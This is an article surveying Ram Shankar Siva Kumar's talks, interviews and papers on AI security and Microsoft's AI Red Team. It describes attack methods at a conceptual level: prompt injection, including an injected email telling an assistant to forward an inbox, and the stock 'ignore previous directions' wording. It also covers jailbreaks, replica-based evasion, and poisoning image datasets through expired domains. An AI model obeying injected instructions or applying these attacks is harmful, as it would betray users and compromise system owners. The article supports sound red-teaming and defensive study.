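# Ram Shankar Siva Kumar's talks and interviews on AI security

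## Who Ram Shankar Siva Kumar is and where he has spoken

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar is a research director at Microsoft who works on AI security. He founded the company's AI Red Team, which attacks Microsoft's own AI systems to find their failures before customers do. He and the machine-learning researcher Hyrum Anderson wrote *Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker* (2023), a book about attacks on AI systems. Since 2019 he has described his work in conference talks, podcasts, press interviews and articles. He has repeatedly argued that organisations adopt AI faster than they learn to secure it, and that generative AI, which produces text and images, needs broader testing than security teams used to do.

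### Career and titles

Siva Kumar joined Microsoft in 2013 from Carnegie Mellon University. *Ram Shankar, Microsoft* (2015), a short professional biography, lists two master's degrees from Carnegie Mellon, one in computer science and one in engineering and technology innovation management. *Artificial Intelligence vs. the Hackers* (2019), the Berkman Klein Center's excerpt from a Bloomberg profile, reports that he accepted a second-round interview because his sister was a fan of *Grey's Anatomy*, a medical drama set in Seattle.

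At the time of that profile, he managed about 18 engineers who used machine learning to catch intruders in the accounts of Microsoft's cloud customers. The system learned each client's usual online behaviour and flagged departures from it, according to Fortune (2019), which reprinted the Bloomberg story. Protecting machine learning itself, the work that made him known, became his main subject only later.

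He usually appears under the title "data cowboy". In Security Unlocked's *Unpacking the New ML Threat Matrix* (2021), a Microsoft podcast episode, he said that the company had no machine-learning engineer position when he arrived, so his boss let him pick a title, and he picked one in honour of Woody, the cowboy in *Toy Story*. The 2015 biography calls him a "Security Data Wrangler", as does O'Reilly's *Ram Shankar Siva Kumar* (2018), a speaker page for a data conference held in March of that year. "Data cowboy" appears in the Bloomberg profile of January 2019 and then in O'Reilly's *Ram Shankar Siva Kumar* (2019), the speaker page for the next year's conference.

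He has also had more conventional titles. InfoconDB's *Ram Shankar Siva Kumar*, an older conference biography, lists him as Principal Program Manager in the Azure Trustworthy ML initiative (Azure is Microsoft's cloud business, and ML is machine learning). NACD's *Ram Shankar Siva Kumar*, a biography from an association of company directors, lists him as Partner Research Director, AI Red Team, as well as a technology policy fellow at Berkeley and a member of a technical advisory board at the University of Washington.

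His longest-running outside post is as an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society. The centre says he studies how to assess the safety of machine-learning systems and what the legal, political and policy consequences are. Its list of his writing starts in 2018 with a paper on how the law should respond when someone manipulates such a system. In 2020 he wrote about the politics of these attacks, the legal risk that researchers run by testing other people's systems, and, with the Harvard Business School professor Frank Nagle, insurance against AI failures. The centre also credits him with founding the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a 2020 catalogue of attacks that Microsoft built with the research organisation MITRE and other partners.

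### When the AI Red Team began

Accounts of when the team started differ by a year, including Siva Kumar's own. WIRED's *Microsoft’s AI Red Team Has Already Made the Case for Itself* and Susanna Ray's July 2024 feature for Microsoft, *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, give 2018, as does his own April 2025 commentary in SC Media, *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team*. But on Afternoon Cyber Tea's *AI* (2023), another Microsoft podcast episode, he recalled that in 2019 he was still putting the team together and "shopping around this idea" to colleagues. CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), based partly on an interview with him, also gives 2019.

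His job descriptions from those years suggest how both dates could be right. In January 2021 the hosts of Security Unlocked introduced him as a member of the Azure Trustworthy ML team. He told them that Anderson worked on detecting attacks, and that Anderson and another colleague, Will Pearce, also attacked Microsoft's machine-learning systems. A year later, the biography that accompanied his talk *Why Has Your Toaster Been through More Security Testing* (2022) did not mention an AI Red Team. By 2023 his biographies listed the team first. Most likely the attack work began inside a wider security group and gradually took on its present name and standing, in which case the founding year depends on which stage one counts.

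There is much less doubt about who founded the red team. The Berkman Klein Center credits Siva Kumar, as do Ann Johnson, the Microsoft executive who hosts Afternoon Cyber Tea, and the show notes to The BlueHat Podcast's *Not with a Bug but with a Sticker* (2023), an episode with Siva Kumar and his co-author, Anderson. Anderson, who was Microsoft's principal architect of trustworthy machine learning before he moved to the AI security company Robust Intelligence, told Johnson that Siva Kumar had been doing this work "for years" and that he himself had joined Siva Kumar at Microsoft. The claim in the SC Media piece that this was the industry's first red team devoted to AI comes from Siva Kumar himself, and he gives no other company's dates for comparison.

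### The terms he uses

A *red team* attacks its own organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before real attackers do. A bank's red team might try to break into the bank's payment network and then report how it got in. Ray traces the name to the Cold War, when the US Defense Department ran exercises in which a red team played the Soviets and a blue team played the United States and its allies.

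*AI red teaming* means probing an AI system for security failures and harmful behaviour, usually before release. A tester might pose as someone in distress to see whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. *Adversarial machine learning* is the older research field behind it, which studies how people can deliberately make machine-learning systems fail and how to defend those systems. Siva Kumar treats the two terms as synonyms in SC Media, but it helps to distinguish them because much of what his team now looks for involves no adversary.

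Four terms from that research field recur in his talks.

- *Evasion* means changing an input so that a trained model misjudges it. Anderson's example on Afternoon Cyber Tea is a photograph of a bus with alterations too small for a person to notice, which a model then labels an ostrich.
- *Data poisoning* happens earlier, during training. An attacker plants bad examples in the training data, say by altering web pages that a developer will later collect, and the finished model misbehaves. Siva Kumar stresses the cost of finding out late: the owner generally has to throw the model away and build another.
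- *Model replication* means building a working copy of someone else's model from its answers or from public information. On Security Unlocked he used the case of GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). OpenAI was releasing it in stages. Before the full version came out, two outside researchers built their own from public data and what they knew of the design, and put it online. He conceded that the copy did not match the original's accuracy.
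- A *black-box attack* needs no knowledge of a model's internals, only the ability to query it.

In 2021 he described a common pattern of attack that combines these techniques. The attacker sends a system many inputs, records its responses, and uses them to build a replica without needing to see inside the original. She then experiments on the replica on her own machine, where the system's owner can't see the trial and error, until she finds inputs that fool it, and submits those inputs to the real system.

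Language models brought two more terms. *Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. For example, an injection succeeds if an assistant summarising a user's email reads a message telling it to ignore its instructions and forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and does so. The title of The BlueHat Podcast's 2025 episode *Ignore Ram Shankar Siva Kumar’s Previous Directions* is a joke on the standard wording of such attacks. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Siva Kumar writes in SC Media that people used early jailbreaks to seek recipes for methamphetamine and ways to hot-wire a car.

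The last type is the *responsible AI failure*, Microsoft's term for harmful output such as offensive, biased or ungrounded content. It can occur without an attacker. CSO Online's article describes a well-known case of ungrounded content, in which Air Canada's customer-service chatbot invented a refund policy for bereaved travellers. A customer relied on it, and the airline had to answer for the mistake in court.

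### The book

Siva Kumar called the book his "pandemic sourdough". He and Anderson had worked together on attacks against AI since about 2016 or 2017, and Anderson says they finished writing before ChatGPT made the subject popular. In early 2022 the working title was still *AI's Achilles Heel*. They wrote for security professionals who were curious about machine learning and for machine-learning engineers who knew nothing about security, so the book explains each field to people in the other. It opens in Magnuson Park in Seattle, where someone holds up a stop sign with a few graffiti-style stickers on it and waits for a car to pass. Siva Kumar and Anderson then follow the reaction through governments, technology companies and underground groups. They interviewed researchers for the book and profile several of them, including Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto, a pioneer of black-box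 attacks who, according to Siva Kumar, began as a graduate student teaching himself machine learning from YouTube videos. Siva Kumar says he wrote the snarkier subheadings, including one about AI that learned from vampire novels. He is giving his royalties to Black in AI. Kevin Scott, who called the book "essential reading", is Microsoft's chief technology officer.

### Where he has spoken

Until 2023 he spoke mostly to specialists. In 2021 he and Kendra Albert of Harvard Law School presented *Smashing the ML Stack for Fun and Lawsuits* at the Black Hat USA security conference. He gave the toaster talk in February 2022 at Enigma, a conference run by the computing association USENIX.

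He has moderated panels at the RSA Conference, one of the security industry's largest gatherings. In June 2022 he moderated a panel on red teaming AI systems, and the security company Adversa AI noted that Google, Microsoft and MITRE took part. TechTarget's *RSAC panel warns AI poses unintended security consequences* (2023) covers a panel he moderated a year later on whether security and responsible AI belong together, whose panelists included Vijay Bolina of Google DeepMind and the researcher Rumman Chowdhury. For 2024, Class Central's *A Preview of AI Safety* lists him as moderator of a keynote panel and a member of the conference's program committee. The warnings that came out of these panels were the panelists' and may not reflect his own views.

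The book led to several appearances between August and October 2023. One of them, at Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, was *A Few Useful Lessons about AI Red Teaming* (Stanford HAI, 2023), described in its abstract as offering eight lessons from a practitioner. In January 2025 the team published eight lessons of its own in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). Siva Kumar is one of the paper's 26 authors.

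Much of his later speaking draws on that paper. He discussed it the week it was released in an interview with the trade magazine CRN, *Microsoft Red Teaming Leader Says AI Threats Novel, But Solvable*, and covered similar ground in SC Media that April. His December 2025 session at a Black Hat conference had nearly the same title as the paper. Black Hat MEA's *Ram Shankar* lists that session along with a book signing and a live podcast recap of the day. A finding that appears in several of these places still comes from one team's experience, so the repetition is not further evidence for it.

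The latest item is *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog. It announces the External Red Team Alliance, through which Microsoft will work with universities, researchers and regional experts.

| Date | Venue | Format and role | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Bloomberg | Press profile | Machine learning that detects intruders |
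| 6 January 2021 | Security Unlocked | Podcast guest | The Threat Matrix |
| 2021 | Black Hat USA | Talk, with Kendra Albert | Attacks on machine learning and the law |
| 2 February 2022 | USENIX Enigma | Talk | Why AI has no security certificate |
| 7 June 2022 | RSA Conference | Panel moderator | Red teaming AI systems |
| 2023 | RSA Conference | Panel moderator | Security and responsible AI |
| August 2023 | WIRED | Press article | The AI Red Team's work |
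| 23 August 2023 | The BlueHat Podcast | Podcast guest, with Anderson | The book |
| 2 October 2023 | Berkman Klein Center | Book event | The book |
| 3 October 2023 | Afternoon Cyber Tea | Podcast guest, with Anderson | The book; security of AI |
| 18 October 2023 | Stanford HAI | Seminar | Eight lessons on AI red teaming |
| 2024 | RSA Conference | Keynote panel moderator | AI safety |
| January 2025 | CRN | Press interview | The "100 products" paper |
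| 10 April 2025 | SC Media | Signed commentary | The team's history and findings |
| 2025 (podcast 11 June) | BlueHat India | Keynote | Threats to AI, with case studies |
| 3 December 2025 | Black Hat MEA | Presentation, book signing, podcast recap | Lessons from 100 generative AI systems |
| 10 June 2026 | CSO Online | Press interview | How AI red teaming has changed |
| 27 July 2026 | Microsoft Security Blog | Signed post | The External Red Team Alliance |

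Nearly all of this information comes from Siva Kumar, who runs the team, and much of it was published through his employer, Microsoft. Security Unlocked, The BlueHat Podcast and Afternoon Cyber Tea are Microsoft programmes, and he gave his keynote at BlueHat India, a Microsoft conference. Johnson was hardly a neutral interviewer, since she had encouraged him to set up the team, signed the blog post announcing the Threat Matrix with him, and read the book before publication. These conversations are good evidence of what he thinks and how he explains it, but weaker evidence that the team's methods work, because nobody in them challenges him. The press interviews are more independent, and CSO Online also spoke to people at HackerOne, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, though those companies have their own business interests in AI security.

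The written record is also uneven. Afternoon Cyber Tea and Security Unlocked have transcripts, so readers can check his wording and the question he was answering. The organisers' pages give abstracts for the Enigma, Stanford and Black Hat MEA talks, and the podcast gives show notes for the BlueHat India keynote. An abstract describes what a speaker planned to cover, which is not always what he said.

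Transcripts also need careful reading. In the Security Unlocked transcript, Siva Kumar appears to hope nobody will think that being open about datasets and machine-learning platforms "is a good idea". He almost certainly said, or meant, a bad idea, because in the next few sentences he rejects security through secrecy and urges listeners to keep opening their systems to scrutiny.

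## His argument that AI is adopted faster than it is secured

Siva Kumar argued in podcasts in 2021 and 2023 that security lags behind AI adoption. He said that companies of every kind now use AI, that attackers need to know very little to break it, and that the people who should defend it lack the tools. His evidence is good on the spread of AI and the lack of tools, but weaker on how attackers behave.

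### The spread of AI

On Afternoon Cyber Tea, he said he had been surprised to learn that Hershey's uses AI to find the ideal number of twists in a Twizzler and that McDonald's uses it to run its supply chain. He said AI was involved in every part of his own day, from the drive to work to an evening with Netflix. He argued that people had adopted the technology for its economic gains without understanding its risks.

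Few would dispute that AI is now widespread, but a system can matter a great deal to a business and still be hard for an outsider to reach. Anyone can type into a public chatbot, while a stranger would probably have to break into Hershey's network to feed anything to the Twizzler model. Siva Kumar's 2020 article with Frank Nagle blurs a related distinction, between attacks and accidents. In the passage that the Berkman Klein Center excerpts, they write that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Uber and Tesla had all had AI systems "tricked, evaded, or unintentionally misled".

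### What an attacker needs to know

Siva Kumar borrows the idea of information asymmetry from security. A defender has to protect every part of a system, while an attacker needs to find only one weakness. Early defenders of AI tried to offset this advantage by keeping their models secret. He told Johnson that secrecy fails because an attacker needs to know "virtually nothing" about a model's internals.

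The stop sign at the start of his book is a poor illustration of that claim, because the researchers knew everything about the models they attacked. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) built two road-sign classifiers and designed stickers to fool them. Their program searched for a pattern that would make a classifier label a stop sign as "Speed Limit 45". It favoured patterns that changed little of the sign, used colours a printer could reproduce, and worked across many photographs from different distances and angles. It confined the changes to patches that looked like graffiti, so that passers-by would ignore them.

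The team then put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. In photographs from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away, the classifier read the sign as "Speed Limit 45" every time. A design that imitated graffiti lettering worked in two thirds of the photographs. The researchers also filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 miles an hour and tested every tenth frame. The classifier misread the sign with black and white stickers as intended in 84.8% of those frames, and it read a clean sign correctly in every frame. Similar stickers worked against the other classifier, which the team had trained mainly on German signs, in 80% of photographs and 87.5% of video frames.

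To get these results, the program needed full access to the classifier, and Eykholt and colleagues left open whether the attack would work without it. They also cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled the picture. With looser, partly random cropping, the rate of intended misreadings fell to about 70% on the first classifier, although 90% of its answers were still wrong.

A real car also needs a detector to find the sign in a street scene before reading it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the stickers did not fool the detectors of the time, a result that *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) also recounts. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method did fool one. They had shown that stickers can defeat an image classifier, but had not tested any car's own software.

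### Copying a model in order to fool it

The attack that Siva Kumar described on Security Unlocked in 2021 needs no inside knowledge of the target, because the attacker practises on a replica. Suppose the target is a filter that labels web pages safe or dangerous. The attacker can train a copy on the filter's labels, then search that copy for weaknesses as thoroughly as the stop-sign researchers searched their own models. A dangerous page that the copy labels safe will fool the real filter only if both models have the same weakness. Models that learn the same task often do, a property researchers call transferability.

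Siva Kumar said that three case studies published with the Threat Matrix showed this pattern. But the pattern depends on getting many answers from the target, and real systems may not give them. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes how Facebook filters spam. The filter's outermost layer looks for automated behaviour and blocks rapid, repeated queries. Further layers check accounts and activity before any model judges the content, and a blocked attacker usually can't tell which layer caught them.

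They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages (fake pages that steal passwords) to get them past seven detectors. The teams could see only the detectors' scores, yet four teams beat every detector with every page, which shows that black-box attacks can work. The winners, two scientists from Kaspersky, had planned to start by copying the detectors. The contest rewarded teams for making fewer queries, so they dropped that plan when they saw a rival succeeding with a few hundred. They won with 320 queries and 42 days of work, relying on a deep knowledge of how web pages are built. Siva Kumar is right that an attacker can succeed without access to the model's internals, but doing so may still require considerable expertise in what the model is judging.

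### The survey of 28 organisations

His best evidence that defenders are unprepared is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), an interview study he published with seven Microsoft colleagues that February. It covered 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. Many worked in cybersecurity, healthcare or government, and the others included a publisher and a food processor. At each one, the researchers interviewed the developer who led model building and the person responsible for security, though sometimes one person held both roles.

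All 28 organisations said that AI security mattered to their business. Only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that gave a satisfactory answer about their defences, 22 said they lacked the right tools. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning toolkits came hardened against attack.

On Security Unlocked, Siva Kumar gave the figure as 25 out of 28, as does the paper's introduction. Three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer, and this figure probably counts them as lacking tools, which hardly changes the proportion (89% instead of 88%). He also said that only three organisations had "even thought about this problem". That is harsher than the interviews support, since six were ready to assign people to it.

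The interviewers also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most.

| Attack | Votes |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 10 |
| Stealing a model | 6 |
| Reconstructing private data from a model (model inversion) | 4 |
| A model with a hidden backdoor | 4 |
| Working out whose data trained a model (membership inference) | 3 |
| Altered inputs that fool a model (adversarial examples) | 2 |
| Five other attacks, including flaws in software dependencies | 0 |

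The votes add up to 29, but the 28 organisations had only one vote each, so at least one number must be slightly wrong. The sample left out start-ups and came mostly from the United States and Europe. It leaned towards security-conscious fields, so it may have made industry look better prepared than it was.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) treats the survey as the first work of its kind. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), inspired by the survey, cites interviews with 72 people that also found low awareness, because practitioners put functionality first. A single round of interviews can show a gap between adoption and security, but not whether that gap is growing, as "faster" implies.

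### The Threat Matrix and ATLAS

Siva Kumar and colleagues recommended a shared catalogue of attacks, and the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix followed later in 2020. It copies the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attacks. Security analysts already used ATT&CK, and Siva Kumar expected them to reject another framework.

Each column of the matrix is a tactic, a goal the attacker has at that stage, such as reconnaissance, initial access or model evasion. The entries below it are techniques for reaching that goal. To gain initial access, an attacker can send a phishing email to a machine-learning engineer or hide a backdoor in a ready-made model that engineers download. An analyst can lay out an attack as a path across the columns. The copying attack would start with reconnaissance, continue with querying the model and building the replica, and end with evasion. Siva Kumar said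 that Microsoft and MITRE included only techniques they had found effective against production systems, so the matrix was not meant to list every technique researchers had thought of.

The matrix is now MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue that has grown to cover language models. Red teams use it to label what they find. For example, Siva Kumar's team once got a model to produce forbidden content by writing instructions across an image. Bullwinkel and colleagues label this in ATLAS terms as access through the model's programming interface, followed by prompt injection.

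### The $60 attack, Unity and the Gartner forecast

Three of the striking claims in these podcasts need correction or context. In 2023 Siva Kumar said that poisoning Common Crawl, a vast archive of web pages that many developers train on, costs 60 dollars. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), whose co-authors include Anderson and Pearce, gives that figure for two other datasets.

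The datasets LAION-400M and COYO-700M list the web addresses of images, with captions. Developers have to download the pictures from the original sites, and some of those sites' domain names have expired. An attacker can buy an expired domain and put up different pictures, and everyone who downloads the dataset's images afterwards will get those instead. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either dataset.

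That is more than enough to do damage. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, all from domains that an attacker could have bought for up to $1,000. A model trained on this copy gave the researchers' target images the wrong labels they intended in 60% of cases. In a second test, they made a filter flag harmless pictures as sexual or otherwise unsuitable in 90% of cases. They did not poison any data that others would download, and they found no sign that a real attacker had used the method.

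Common Crawl's curators save pages and distribute the copies, so buying a domain later does not alter a saved copy. The $60 price therefore does not apply to Common Crawl, but Carlini and colleagues suspected that it had weaknesses of its own and thought that poisoning would be harder to prevent there.

The maintainers of the image lists can apply a conventional fix by publishing a digital fingerprint of each picture, so that downloaders can reject any picture that has changed. The maintainers of six datasets did this after the researchers warned them. But harmless resizing also changes the fingerprint, so downloaders reject some usable pictures too. In one dataset, 2.9 million pictures were still online but only 1.1 million matched the originals.

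Siva Kumar's other poisoning example was Unity, a company that makes software for video games. By his account, Unity disclosed on an earnings call that it had trained a model on bad data, had to discard the model and build another, and lost millions of dollars. He called this "inadvertent poisoning". It is a good example of what bad training data can cost, but it isn't evidence that anyone poisons data on purpose, because his account involves no attacker.

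The Gartner forecast has held up worst. In January 2021 Siva Kumar cited Gartner's prediction that 30% of all cyberattacks in 2022 would involve attacks on machine learning, as proof that the threat was no "pie in the sky". Apruzzese and colleagues quote the forecast as covering "training-data poisoning, model theft, or adversarial examples". In August 2022 they searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". The database does not count cyberattacks in general, so these results can't be turned into a percentage to compare with Gartner's. But if nearly a third of all attacks had been of this kind, they would have been much easier to find.

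### The objection his co-author helped write

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues object that real attackers seldom use the methods common in the research literature. Many of those methods compute gradients, which measure how each small change to an input would shift the model's answer, so an attacker can calculate the best change instead of guessing.

To see what attackers do in practice, the researchers examined about 4,600 phishing pages that had confused a commercial detector in July 2022 and picked out 100 that might have been deliberate attempts to fool it. The tricks were simple. Attackers had blurred, cropped or stretched the company's logo, restyled its name, or left the name out. The researchers conceded that they could not prove how anyone had made a given page. Their sample also came from pages the detector had marked as uncertain, so it would not have included attacks that fooled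 the detector completely.

One analyst surveyed by Siva Kumar and colleagues in 2020 said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic" compared with targeted phishing emails and malware. Siva Kumar takes such answers as a sign of unreadiness. Apruzzese and colleagues find it surprising that practitioners' views have changed so little, but they also stress that economics drives both attackers and defenders. An attacker who can succeed with a blurred logo has no reason to spend money on a more sophisticated attack, and a defender with a limited budget may be right to deal with phishing first.

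The objection is less damaging to Siva Kumar's claim that attacks take little knowledge, because if cropping a logo is enough, they take even less than he said. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for systems that detect network intrusions, citing Apruzzese, who found no concrete evidence that a real attacker had used gradients to evade such a system.

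Siva Kumar's team has since accepted the objection. Bullwinkel and colleagues made it one of their eight lessons and reported that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better. They advise red teams to try simple techniques first. This was only a partial change of mind, since the Threat Matrix had included phishing emails from the start.

### Attacks on AI systems by 2026

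Attacks on working AI systems are now much easier to document. Microsoft (2026) investigated three break-ins. Attackers broke into LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from a company's applications to AI models and holds the access keys for them. They stole keys and database records, then used the machine to mine cryptocurrency. They altered RAGFlow, which helps language models draw on a company's documents, so that it sent them the credentials for any AI provider a customer set up. They also broke into Kestra, a tool for running automated workflows, where they looked for passwords and mined cryptocurrency.

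The attackers probably got in through flaws in internet-facing software. They did not have to fool, copy or poison a model. Microsoft could not tell which flaw they had used in RAGFlow. The likely route into LiteLLM included a weakness in a component it was built on, which is close to the software dependencies category that received no votes in 2020.

The security company Wiz set up decoy servers that posed as AI services. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes sustained attacks on them, with tools adapted to each service. Some attackers tried prompt injection, which targets the model itself. According to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*, others probed for a login flaw with access tokens as short as a single character. Decoys can show what attackers try, but not how often those attempts succeed against real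 companies.

Attacks that merely use AI are evidence about attackers' tools, not evidence for Siva Kumar's argument that organisations protect their AI systems badly. eSecurity Planet mentions recent intrusions in which AI helped with reconnaissance and credential theft. Microsoft noticed that some of the malicious code in its own cases had the tidy structure and explanatory comments often associated with generated code, but it drew no conclusion about who or what wrote it.

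### "Old wine"

He told Johnson that, for defenders, AI is "old wine" in a new bottle. He would ask a company the same questions about AI as about any other software: whether its developers follow a secure process, whether a response team is ready, and what practical advice its engineers get. In 2021 he also urged listeners to "assume breach", which means planning for an attacker to get in and preparing to detect and remove her. Anderson similarly suggested starting with basic precautions, such as deciding which data an AI system may rely on and what it may do automatically.

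The model for this is the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of practices that Microsoft developed after a computer worm hit its server software in 2001. The company stopped writing new software for two months to fix known security bugs. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that Windows Vista had 45% fewer reported vulnerabilities than Windows XP, which came before the change.

He added that AI would change security "a lot" as well as not very much. One large change is that AI models can be harder to repair than ordinary software, which a company can usually patch. When users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, the company took it offline, but a company may be unable to do that with a model that already runs on customers' devices. Siva Kumar and colleagues did not know how to check that a repaired model would perform as well as the old one and no longer have its weaknesses.

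The 2026 break-ins fit his remedy well. Microsoft advised installing updates, requiring logins, keeping management pages off the public internet, limiting permissions and replacing exposed keys, most of which were already familiar to administrators twenty years ago.

Johnson said she did not think defenders were fighting a losing battle, and Siva Kumar agreed, saying "absolutely not". He said security veterans had already lived through the arrival of the internet, the cloud and connected devices, and could pass on their "battle scars". He was also pleased that anyone with a browser could now look for failures in a language model. These remarks were mainly encouragement, and his own survey gives some reason for caution, since all 28 organisations surveyed already knew the Security Development Lifecycle but most still lacked the tools to protect their models.

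## What he says red teaming generative AI involves

Siva Kumar thinks generative AI systems still have ordinary security flaws, but he also says that language models forced his team to change whom it imitates, what it looks for and whom it hires.

### From state attackers to teenagers

In 2026 he told CSO Online that in 2019 he would have described his job as emulating nation states and "advanced persistent threats", the well-funded groups that break into a network and stay there unnoticed. The team mainly tested three properties that security professionals call the CIA triad: confidentiality (outsiders can't read private data), integrity (they can't alter it) and availability (the system keeps running for the people who need it).

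In 2019 Siva Kumar was already writing about failures that involve no attacker, even if he did not yet see them as his team's main work. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) separates intentional failures, which an adversary causes, from unintentional ones, in which a system does something formally correct but unsafe. A cleaning robot that knocks over a vase while taking the shortest route to the dirt would be an example of an unintentional failure.

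In 2023, Microsoft called AI red teaming an umbrella term for testing both security and responsible AI. Under this definition, a tester might try to steal a model and might also check whether it produces stereotypes or glorifies violence.

Siva Kumar identifies GPT-4 as the turning point. His team had access to it before ChatGPT came out in 2022, and he writes in SC Media that the team's tools, processes and list of known failures all stopped working. A likely reason is that the older tools mostly attacked classifiers, which pick a label from a fixed list. A program can detect a successful attack on a classifier by checking whether the label changed, but a chatbot answers in free text, so someone has to judge whether the answer is harmful.

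Ray describes a more gradual change. While Siva Kumar's group looked for security flaws, Forough Poursabzi led other Microsoft researchers who studied the harm that generative models could do, and the groups later began working together. In the same feature, Siva Kumar attributes the team's success to anticipating change, which is hard to reconcile with his later account of having to "start all over again". Perhaps GPT-4 did break the tools, but Microsoft already employed people who knew what new ones should test for.

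His testers now often play what he calls "a teenager with a potty mouth", someone with no technical training but plenty of time and imagination. In SC Media, he says they also play malicious adults with little skill. His evidence for focusing on amateurs is a search of 4Chan, Reddit, Discord and X, where his team found many popular handwritten jailbreaks but none of the computer-generated strings that researchers study. The search is good evidence that amateurs can break language models, but much weaker evidence about professional attackers, who have little reason to post their methods on Reddit.

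Sven Cattell, who organised a large public test of language models at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, thinks people use the term "red teaming" too broadly. In a summary of a 2024 talk, published in the security newsletter tl;dr sec, he argued that testing for bias or stopping a model from saying bad things isn't really red teaming, because there is no adversary. He included his own "misnamed" event in the criticism.

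Siva Kumar told Ray that security and responsible AI are "different facets of the same coin" and that a company should look at all of a system's risks together before release. That is a good reason to run both kinds of test, whatever they are called. But Cattell's complaint also matters in practice, because a company that pays for "red teaming" and gets a bias audit may wrongly believe that its system has withstood an attack.

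### Why testers repeat an attack

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so testers learn little from a single failed attack. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, a company that organises security testing by outside hackers, makes this point in CSO Online. He says the same attack might work once, 10 times or 90 times in 100 attempts. Pete Bryan, technical lead of Microsoft's AI Red Team, adds that testers must also vary the conditions.

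If an attack works with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For an attack that works 1% of the time, a tester who tries it ten times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it work. She would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once, and a bored teenager may well make that many.

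Microsoft made the same point in 2023, saying that with traditional software, unlike language models, a technique always gives the same result on the same input. That exaggerates the difference, because some ordinary software flaws depend on timing and appear only occasionally. Microsoft also gave a second reason to repeat tests: developers often change the hidden instructions that guide a chatbot, so earlier results may no longer apply.

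Microsoft's example of thorough testing was its Bing chatbot, which dozens of experts had probed for hundreds of hours before release. The Decoder's *Microsoft explains how it's red teaming GPT-4 and other AI models* found this an odd choice, because the chatbot produced abusive replies after launch and Microsoft had to restrict its chats. The testers may have missed the problem, or Microsoft may have released the chatbot even though they reported it.

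### How the team describes an attack

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how the team records its findings. Each record names the *system* under test, the *actor* the testers imitate, the steps they took, the *weakness* that made the attack possible and the *impact*. The team describes the steps using three terms from conventional security. A *tactic* is a stage of the attack, a *technique* is a way of completing that stage, and a *procedure* is the exact sequence needed to reproduce the result. The actor can be a scammer or an ordinary customer who means no harm, so the team can use the same form to record a break-in or an offensive answer.

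The paper's fifth case study shows how the scheme works. The team examined an application that used generative AI to process videos. It relied on an old version of FFmpeg, a widely used free program for handling video and sound, which had a flaw called server-side request forgery. Such a flaw lets an outsider make a server send requests for her. Because the server sits inside the company's network, it can often reach machines that the outsider can't.

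| Part of the scheme | The video case |
|---|---|
| System | A generative AI application that processes videos |
| Actor | A user with hostile intent |
| Tactics and techniques | Reconnaissance, by scanning the service; initial access, through a public-facing application; gaining higher privileges, through a software flaw |
| Procedure | Find out what software the service uses, prepare a malicious file, upload it, and check the reply for details of internal resources |
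| Weakness | Server-side request forgery in an outdated component |
| Impact | Privileges the attacker should not have |

This attack does not depend on fooling the model, and the fix was conventional too. The service's engineers updated FFmpeg and ran it in an isolated environment without network access. The case supports Siva Kumar's view that old flaws persist, and it is a reason to test the whole product. Sherrets compares the model to a car's engine and advises companies to "red team the entire car".

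Siva Kumar used the case in his January 2025 interview with CRN. If a company leaves an old video library unpatched, he said, an attacker "is not going to break in. She's going to log in." The line fits the case badly, because security people usually say that attackers "log in" when they use stolen passwords. This attacker exploits a software flaw, which most people would call breaking in.

### The eight lessons

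The paper draws eight lessons from tests of more than 100 products:

1. Work out what a system can do and where people will use it.
2. Simple attacks can break an AI system without any gradient calculations.
3. Red teaming and safety benchmarks do different jobs.
4. Automation lets a team cover more risks.
5. People remain essential.
6. Responsible AI harms are common but hard to measure.
7. Language models make existing security risks worse and add new ones.
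8. Nobody ever finishes securing an AI system.

The first lesson is to start from the harm testers fear and work backwards to the attacks that could cause it. A model that summarises patients' records deserves more attention than the same model helping someone write stories. The model's capabilities also matter, because there is little point in hiding instructions in a code that a small model can't read, or in testing it for weapons knowledge it doesn't have.

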